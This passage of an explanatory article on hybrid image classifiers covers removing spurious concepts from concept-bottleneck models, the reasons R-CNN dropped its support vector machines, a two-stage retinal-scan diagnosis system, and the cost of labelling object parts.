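Another test used everyday photographs in which beds, for example, appeared mostly with cats during training and with dogs in the test. Deleting "cat" reduced accuracy on beds from 78% to zero for the linear model and from 87% to 82% for the additive one. Although the spurious concepts no longer helped identify the correct class in the test photographs, deleting them lowered average accuracy across six such shifts by 6.9 points for the linear model and 1.7 points for the additive one.

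In the Waterbirds test, the additive model used four bird concepts, such as "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", along with "lake", "sea", "harbor", "tree" and some textures. The researchers sorted the concepts into bird and background by hand, counting the textures as background. They first set the background concepts' contributions to zero, and separately retrained the decision stage on the bird concepts alone. The table gives accuracy for each combination of bird and background.

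| Model | Change | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Additive | Background deleted | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
| Additive | Retrained on bird concepts | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |
| Linear | None | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Linear | Background deleted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
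| Linear | Retrained on bird concepts | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |

Deletion raised the additive model's accuracy for landbirds over water by 39.7 points, but lowered it by 23.2 points for waterbirds on land and by 53.2 points for waterbirds on water. After deletion, the model classified most images as landbirds.

Deleting a spurious concept can leave a rule that needs retraining, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a rule adds 2 points for a duck-like body and 4 for a lake, subtracts 3, and classifies the bird as a waterbird if the total is above zero. A duck on a lake scores 3, which is correct, but a duck in a forest scores −1 and a sparrow by a lake scores 1, which are both wrong. If someone deletes the lake, every duck scores −1 and every sparrow −3, so the rule classifies every bird as a landbird. The sparrow by the lake is now correct, but every duck is wrong because the 2 points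 for its body don't outweigh the 3 subtracted. The duck-like body still separates the birds perfectly, so the rule only needs a new constant, such as −1, which retraining can find.

After deletion, the linear model is reported to get every usual pairing right and every unusual one wrong, which would require it to identify the background perfectly. Bénard and colleagues say the model had no useful signal left, but a model without any signal would give every picture the same answer, and would get all landbirds right or all waterbirds right. The row may contain an error, so the additive model is better evidence of what deletion does.

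Retraining on the bird concepts raised the additive model's accuracy by 10.1 points for landbirds on water and 6.4 points for waterbirds on land. The linear model gained 13.3 and 13.1 points on the same groups. Both models became somewhat worse at recognising waterbirds on water, as expected when they lose a helpful cue.

These are improvements, but both models still misclassified most waterbirds on land. Every concept they used was named after a bird feature, so a person reading the retrained rules would find nothing left to delete. The retrained stage had learned from the same skewed pictures, and CLIP scores the whole picture, so "duck-like body" may well score higher when water surrounds the bird.

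An ordinary decision tree is harder to edit than either of these models. If someone removes a test from the middle of a tree, the images that reach that point have no branch to take, and the part of the tree below it has to be retrained. Hand-written rules are easier to edit. For example, removing "on a desk" from the rule "mug if loop handle, open top and on a desk" improves the rule.

### Deleting, then retraining on different terms

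Enouen and Galhotra found that ordinary retraining can replace one spurious concept with another. Before editing, their bottleneck's top five concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After a person deleted the background concepts and the model was retrained, "bamboo" was among the top five. The training pictures still showed most landbirds on land, so any remaining concept that detected land helped the model identify landbirds. Bénard and colleagues had prevented this by allowing only bird concepts, which required somebody to approve every concept.

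Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training pictures' influence as well. It requires only a list of unwanted concepts and has three steps.

1. Run every training picture through the bottleneck and record its scores for the unwanted concepts. These scores stand in for labels of the background.
2. Give each picture a weight, so that the unwanted concepts no longer predict the class.
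3. Add pieces or images of unwanted concepts to some pictures without changing their labels, mostly to those where the background matches the class.

The weights come from a classifier that tries to tell the real data from a shuffled copy. In the copy, the program has reassigned the class labels at random, so that the background says nothing about the bird. If η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a particular pair of background scores and label came from the shuffled copy, the weight is:

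u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half of the training pictures show waterbirds, half have a water background, and 95% of the birds are on their usual background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled copy, so an ideal classifier gives η = 25 / 27.5, or about 0.91, and their weight is 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the copy, so their weight is about 0.53. After weighting, the two groups count equally in training.

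Kirichenko and colleagues got a similar balance by choosing pictures according to known backgrounds. Here a person marks a handful of concepts to ignore, and the bottleneck labels the pictures. This may be the best practical argument for named concepts, since a person can mark "lake" once instead of labelling lakes in thousands of photographs.

Enouen and Galhotra asked six people to pick out spurious concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net, which uses a CNN, represents each concept by similar patches from training photographs, so the users looked at pictures. Post-hoc CBM represents concepts by words. The second dataset, MetaShift, contains everyday photographs in which objects appear alongside others that can mislead a classifier, like the beds and cats. The table gives average worst-group accuracy.

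| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, retraining with weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Deleted, full CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

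Deletion alone helped PIP-Net a little and harmed Post-hoc CBM a lot. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net had about 100 to 200, while Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 and relied on the background instead of useful bird concepts. This explanation fits the results of Neuhaus and colleagues, who switched off harmful features in an ordinary network with a much longer feature list and lost very little accuracy. If they are right, a short list is easier to read but harder to edit safely, because each item has more influence on the decision.

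CBDebug gave the best result in three of the four columns. Weights alone did better in the fourth, but results there varied by about 15 points either way between sessions, so the difference means little. The gains on PIP-Net were 7.5 and 4.9 points. These results are still well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached on Waterbirds with balanced pictures and no concepts. The users also knew they were looking for spurious concepts, whereas someone inspecting a model in ordinary use may not be looking for them.

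A chatbot could make the choices instead of users when the concepts were described in words. With the chatbot's choices, CBDebug reached 58.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 87.5% on that of MetaShift, close to the results with human choices. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the score rose from 39.3 to 58.0, only slightly above the 50 that guessing would get.

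The chatbot judged the concepts only by their names. After ordinary retraining, the landbird list also included "green primary color", which sounds like a feature of a bird but might respond to leaves. Neither a chatbot nor a person can tell which from the name, whereas users of PIP-Net saw the patches that activated each concept. Enouen and Galhotra also acknowledge that wrong feedback can undo the gains, and that their method treats a concept as spurious for the whole task. It therefore can't handle a concept that belongs to one class but misleads the model about another. For example, in a classifier that recognises both keyboards and mugs, keys are part of a keyboard but would mislead the model about mugs.

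### Penalising the wrong reasons

A designer can also train the model not to use a concept, instead of deleting it. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) describes this approach using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The datasets, called CLEVR-Hans, are named partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. One module of the system separates the scene into objects and identifies their properties, and the rest decides the class. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on whether the label is right. The corrective version adds a term for the model's explanation, so a user's feedback about the reasons can also affect training.

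The researchers trained the first module separately, with labels, on the original scenes, so that any misleading shortcut would come from the decision and not from the detectors. This is a fair test of whether people can correct the rules, but it leaves out the harder case in which the handle detector itself has learned from pictures of desks.

Padalkar and colleagues have similarly used NeSyFOLD's extracted rules to retrain a CNN away from unwanted concepts. Retraining changes the detectors, which editing the rules does not. But a person choosing which concept to forbid has to rely on the filter's name, and some filters, such as Townsend and colleagues' "TreesMisc", have no clear meaning to forbid.

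## How have these hybrids fared in practical use?

A hybrid can be useful even if it depends on the background as much as an ordinary network does, because it might be more accurate, need fewer labelled images, or be easier to adapt when conditions change. One hybrid, the object detector R-CNN, was widely used for a while, and then its lead inventor removed the classical part.

### Support vector machines in object detection

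An object detector has to find each object in a photograph and draw a box around it, as well as name it. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, introduced R-CNN, which works in three steps:

1. A separate program proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object.
2. A CNN turns the contents of each box into a list of 4,096 numbers.
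3. A linear support vector machine for each class scores the list.

R-CNN scored a mean average precision of 53.7 out of 100 on PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard test with 20 kinds of object. The score is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. An earlier system that used the same kind of boxes scored 35.1. It also used support vector machines, but on hand-designed measurements, so the improvement came from the CNN's features.

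Some of those features responded to people or text, and others to dot patterns or shiny reflections, although nobody had chosen what they should mean. The team found this by looking at the boxes that activated individual features most strongly. The most successful way of cropping the boxes included a 16-pixel border of background and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the alternatives.

The team used support vector machines partly for historical reasons. They started with a CNN that had been trained on ImageNet and had no layer for the new classes. Later they trained the network further on the detection photographs, which gave it a last layer for those classes. Using that layer instead of the support vector machines lowered the score on the 2007 version of the test from 54.2 to 50.9.

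Girshick and colleagues suspected that the training examples explained much of this difference. The network's layer learned from boxes that only roughly fitted an object and from random background boxes, while the support vector machines learned from exactly fitting boxes and the background boxes that were hardest to reject. They guessed that adjusting the network's training would close the gap.

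Two years later, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) showed that this was right. The new detector classifies objects with the network's own last layer, but Girshick also fitted support vector machines to the network's features for comparison. The table gives scores on the 2007 test for three sizes of network.

| Network | R-CNN, support vector machines | Fast R-CNN, support vector machines | Fast R-CNN, own last layer |
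|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58.5 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| Medium | 60.2 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| Large (VGG16) | 66.0 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

Within Fast R-CNN, the network's own classification layer beat support vector machines by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The old R-CNN was still slightly ahead on the two smaller networks, so accuracy was not the main argument for replacing the support vector machines. Fast R-CNN took most of its background training examples from boxes that slightly overlapped an object, and Girshick thought this roughly selected for hard examples. That may be why the support vector machines lost their earlier advantage.

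Engineers moved away from R-CNN's hybrid design mainly for practical reasons. They had to train it in three separate stages: the network, the support vector machines, and a final stage that adjusted the boxes. Between stages, they had to save the features of every box to disk. With VGG16, computing and saving the features for 5,000 photographs took two and a half days on a graphics processor and hundreds of gigabytes of storage. Fast R-CNN trains everything in one stage without saving features, which cut training time from 84 hours to 9.5.

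Fast R-CNN also processed a photograph in 0.32 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for R-CNN. Most of the speedup came from running the convolutional layers once per photograph instead of the whole CNN once per box, rather than from removing the support vector machines. Another detector, SPPnet, already shared the computation in this way and still used support vector machines.

Freezing the CNN affected accuracy much more than the choice of classifier did. When Girshick trained only the layers after the convolutional ones, VGG16's score dropped from 66.9 to 61.4. R-CNN avoided most of this loss by training the whole network with an ordinary last layer before fitting the support vector machines. A hybrid that puts a tree on a ready-made, frozen network skips that training and risks the same loss.

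*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) reports that SPPnet and MR-CNN still needed saved features to train separate support vector machines, but that Fast R-CNN had shown this stage was unnecessary. However, this history is evidence about classical classifiers trained on unnamed features, and none of these detectors used parts to decide what an object was.

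### Mapping the tissue before the diagnosis

A system for reading eye scans is better evidence for splitting the work. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to judge how urgently patients need treatment. Its input is a three-dimensional scan of the retina made with near-infrared light.

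The first network labels every point in the scan as one of 15 classes, which include healthy layers, signs of disease and faults in the image. The second network, rather than a tree, estimates the probability of each diagnosis from this tissue map alone. A simple rule then recommends one of four levels of referral, from "urgent" to "observation only", according to the most urgent disease detected.

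People outlined the tissues in 877 scans, but in only about 3 of the 128 slices in each, which is about as much work as outlining 21 whole scans. The first network then mapped the tissues in 14,884 other scans, and the second network learned from those maps and the patients' confirmed diagnoses.

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scan, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. Five of the experts performed almost as well as the system when they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

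A single network trained to go directly from scan to referral also had an error of 5.5%, so deciding from the tissue map did not change accuracy. Koh and colleagues found the same for knee x-rays, but not for birds. In both medical tasks, the intermediate labels are close to what doctors use to decide.

The advantage appeared when the team tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. The error rate was 46.6% at first, because the first network marked unfamiliar patterns in the scans as extra layers of retina. The team then outlined tissues in 527 slices from 152 of the new scans and retrained the first network on old and new scans together. They did not change the second network or label any new scans with a referral decision. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients.

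An error rate of 3.4% is not significantly better than 5.5% with so few patients. The human experts, who also had the notes, were wrong for 1.7% to 3.4% of patients. The results were less impressive in a smaller trial on a third type of scanner, where outlining six scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% (10 of 61 scans) to 9.8% (6 of 61).

A new scanner is like a new background because it changes how every image looks without changing the disease. The split system still failed because its part detector had learned what tissue looks like on one machine, just as a handle detector may learn what handles look like on desks. But the split made the repair easier, because what the second network had learned about disease still applied once the tissue maps were correct. An end-to-end network has no intermediate map that can be kept consistent across scanners, so adapting it would ordinarily require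 new scans with known diagnoses.

The map also helps people check the system. The team had trained five copies of the first network, and their maps of the unfamiliar scans differed widely, which could alert a hospital that something was wrong. A doctor can also see from the map which tissue the system has labelled as fluid. This may help in ambiguous cases, which are common. Even with all the information, the eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of patients.

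A map discards whatever its labels leave out. De Fauw and colleagues expect this to be a problem for diseases whose signs are too fine to record with one label per point. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* reports a similar difficulty with the same kind of scan. Classification sometimes improved when software first divided the scan into layers. Marking the boundaries between layers worked better than replacing each layer with a flat colour, probably because it left the texture inside each layer visible.

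### Classical classifiers in medical and industrial studies

Many medical and industrial studies still follow R-CNN's approach and fit a random forest, boosted trees or a support vector machine to a CNN's features. For example, *Heterogeneous Information Fusion for Robot-Based Automated Monitoring of Bearings in Harsh Environments* describes a monitoring system for industrial machinery in which a random forest and boosted trees replace the CNN's last layers.

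High accuracy in such a study is weak evidence for the classical classifier unless the researchers also trained an end-to-end network on the same images. The classifier also needs testing at another site, because it may depend on one hospital's practices. *Deep Feature–Based Detection of Chiari Malformation Type I from Sagittal T2-Weighted MRI* averages its results over five held-out portions of its own dataset of brain scans. It sensibly keeps all of a patient's images in the same portion, so the classifier can't score well by recognising a patient it has already seen. But testing on the study's own dataset can't show how well the classifier would do elsewhere.

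Two recent studies include both an end-to-end baseline and images from a second hospital. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Test images | End-to-end CNN | Classical classifier on CNN features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium deposits in the shoulder | 480 from the training hospital | 0.956 | 0.961 |
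| Calcium deposits in the shoulder | 308 from another hospital | 0.940 | 0.942 |
| Osteoporosis from dental x-rays | 56 from another hospital | 0.786 | 0.722 |

The shoulder study is the fairer comparison. In *Interpretable deep learning for rotator cuff calcific tendinopathy diagnosis*, Miranda Bautista, Llorente Peris and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG19 network on 4,268 x-rays, half of which showed calcium deposits in the tendons. They then froze the network's weights, removed features that largely duplicated others, and kept the 139 that a random forest ranked most useful. They tried five classical methods, including a single decision tree, and chose the support vector machine for the final comparison.

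Neither difference in AUC was statistically significant. At the second hospital, both classifiers found 132 of the 154 shoulders with deposits. The CNN raised a false alarm for 13 of the 154 healthy shoulders and the support vector machine for 17. This was a demanding test for both because the images there showed the shoulder from a different angle and about a fifth came from another manufacturer's machine.

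The hybrid also needed the end-to-end network to be finished first, because it took its features from that network. This extra work did not improve accuracy. Miranda Bautista and colleagues point out that the hybrid isn't readable either, since it classifies unnamed features. They conclude that the end-to-end network is simpler to use and easier to explain, because a heatmap can show where the network found evidence of a deposit.

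In the osteoporosis study, the classical classifiers did worse than CNNs trained end to end, but the evidence is weak. *Development of AI-Based Predictive Models for Osteoporosis Diagnosis in Postmenopausal Women* (Fanelli, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) used only 245 x-rays for training and internal tests. The researchers took features from five ready-made CNNs and kept the seven most useful from each. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, was the best classical method, and its AUC at the second hospital ranged from 0.473 to 0.722, depending on the CNN. The researchers also trained the five CNNs end to end in four different ways. The highest AUC was 0.786, but this was the best of many attempts on only 56 images, and most of the others did no better than the best classical classifier.

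The results for that winning network probably contain a mistake as well. Fanelli and colleagues report that it recognised 90.5% of the women with osteoporosis and 37.1% of those without, with an overall accuracy of 57.1%. Since 35 women had the disease and 21 did not, the three figures are consistent only if the first two are swapped. The network would then have recognised 19 of the 21 women without osteoporosis but only 13 of the 35 with it, missing too many cases to be much use for screening.

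Neither study found a benefit from the classical classifier that held up at a second hospital, and the fairer one found no significant benefit even at the first, though two studies can't represent the whole literature. The one method a person could read may also be the least accurate. In *XcepFusion for brain tumor detection using a hybrid transfer learning framework*, a single decision tree on a frozen CNN's features was less accurate than logistic regression, a random forest and a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours.

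### What part labels cost

Detecting named parts requires labels, and PartImageNet++ gives a good idea of how much labeling is involved. The dataset, which was used in the comparison of part-based designs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, contains 100,000 images, 100 from each class, with 406,364 outlined parts of about 3,300 kinds. Li and colleagues took the outlines for 90 classes from an earlier dataset and had people draw the rest.

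Someone had to decide what an object's parts were before anyone could outline them. For a hammer, the team could use Wikidata, a public database of facts, which listed a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Where no list existed, they asked volunteers which parts seemed important for recognising the object. This approach didn't work for some objects, such as the flatworm, which has no obvious parts. Its only "part" is the whole flatworm, so a rule about parts can't add anything.

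Inspectors checked ten images from every class, and if two of them broke the guidelines, annotators had to redo the whole class. The project discarded 37,505 poor images. The work took 8,000 hours, or a little over five minutes for each of the 91,000 newly labelled images. At that rate, labelling all of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would take roughly 114,000 hours.

The automatic labels that Li and colleagues used for the other images were essential. With only the hand-drawn labels, their best design scored 65.5% on ordinary images and 33.0% under attack. These scores were 2.3 and 6.1 points lower than with the automatic labels added, and worse than those of a network with no part labels. Li and colleagues suspect the design had fitted the labelled images too closely.

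The automatic part labels are better because the software is given the object label for each picture. If the label is "cat", the software rules out every part that doesn't belong to a cat. For a hybrid that should work out the object from its parts, this creates the risk De Santis and colleagues warn about, that the part labels contain clues to the object label.

Part labels also helped slightly when there were very few examples to learn from. In one test, where classifiers had to choose among five new classes after seeing one example of each, adding part labels raised one method's accuracy from 62.8% to 64.0% and another's from 73.8% to 74.7%. With five examples of each class, the gains were 0.9 and 0.7 points. The labels also improved the outlines that networks drew around whole objects, particularly for larger networks. These gains are small for 8,000 hours of work, and they come mostly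 from using parts as extra training material.

Li and colleagues tried two ready-made models for outlining the parts, but neither could do the job in their tests. SAM, a general tool for cutting objects out of pictures, often separated parts with clear edges but did poorly on a camel, whose parts blend into each other. It also didn't name the pieces. VLPart could name parts, but only roughly and only for the kinds of object it had been trained on. Newer tools may do better.

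### What image systems use in 2026

CNNs are no longer the obvious choice for the first stage. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of systems that combine neural networks with rules or logic, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) criticise NeSyFOLD for depending on CNNs, which transformers have overtaken. Padalkar and Gupta's later version avoids this problem by working with vision transformers. In medical imaging, however, researchers still often use older CNNs, as both of the two-hospital studies did.

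Much recent research on concept bottlenecks uses a frozen CLIP network to score photographs against phrases, which a language model can supply. When prompted to describe a mug, the language model might return "loop handle", "open top" and "flat base". Label-free CBM, one of the three bottlenecks that Zhang and colleagues tested on damaged images, gets its concepts from a language model.

Using a language model to write the list of concepts removes most of the labelling work. A designer can have a list for 1,000 classes within hours and change it just as quickly. But CLIP still scores the whole photograph, so a desk in the photograph can raise the score for "loop handle", and the language model can't check for this because it only writes the list. PartImageNet++ took so much labour largely because people marked where each part was, and a list of phrases doesn't include that information.

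Systems with explicit rules have been harder to use outside the laboratory. Delvecchio and colleagues started from 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024 at leading conferences on language and vision. They concluded that complicated subjects are hard to capture in rules written in advance, which holds back practical use. They also found that researchers often test such systems on artificial data and toy tasks designed to suit the new method, which makes fair comparisons difficult.

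One of their examples, a system for spotting misleading news posts that combine a picture with text, is closer to a real application. Neural networks estimate whether someone has altered the picture, whether the picture and text disagree, and whether the picture comes from an unrelated event. A single rule then labels the post as fake if any of these conditions is true. The system was a few points less accurate than a competitor without rules, though Delvecchio and colleagues think the competitor's newer vision models may explain the difference. The rule is easy to understand, but as with the mug's handle, the hard part is determining whether its conditions are true.

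There is little public evidence of these hybrids in routine use. De Fauw and colleagues proposed a randomised trial as the next step for their eye-scan system. Miranda Bautista and colleagues want theirs compared with human readers and tested on a realistic mix of patients before hospitals rely on it. Factories may well apply trees or rules to the output of neural detectors without publishing the details. An inspection rule such as "reject the part if the crack is longer than two millimetres" would suit this design, since the manufacturer already has a written standard and can measure the crack.

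Driving software has often combined neural detectors with hand-written rules, but the rules mostly govern what the car does, such as stopping for a pedestrian. A neural network still determines whether an object is a pedestrian.
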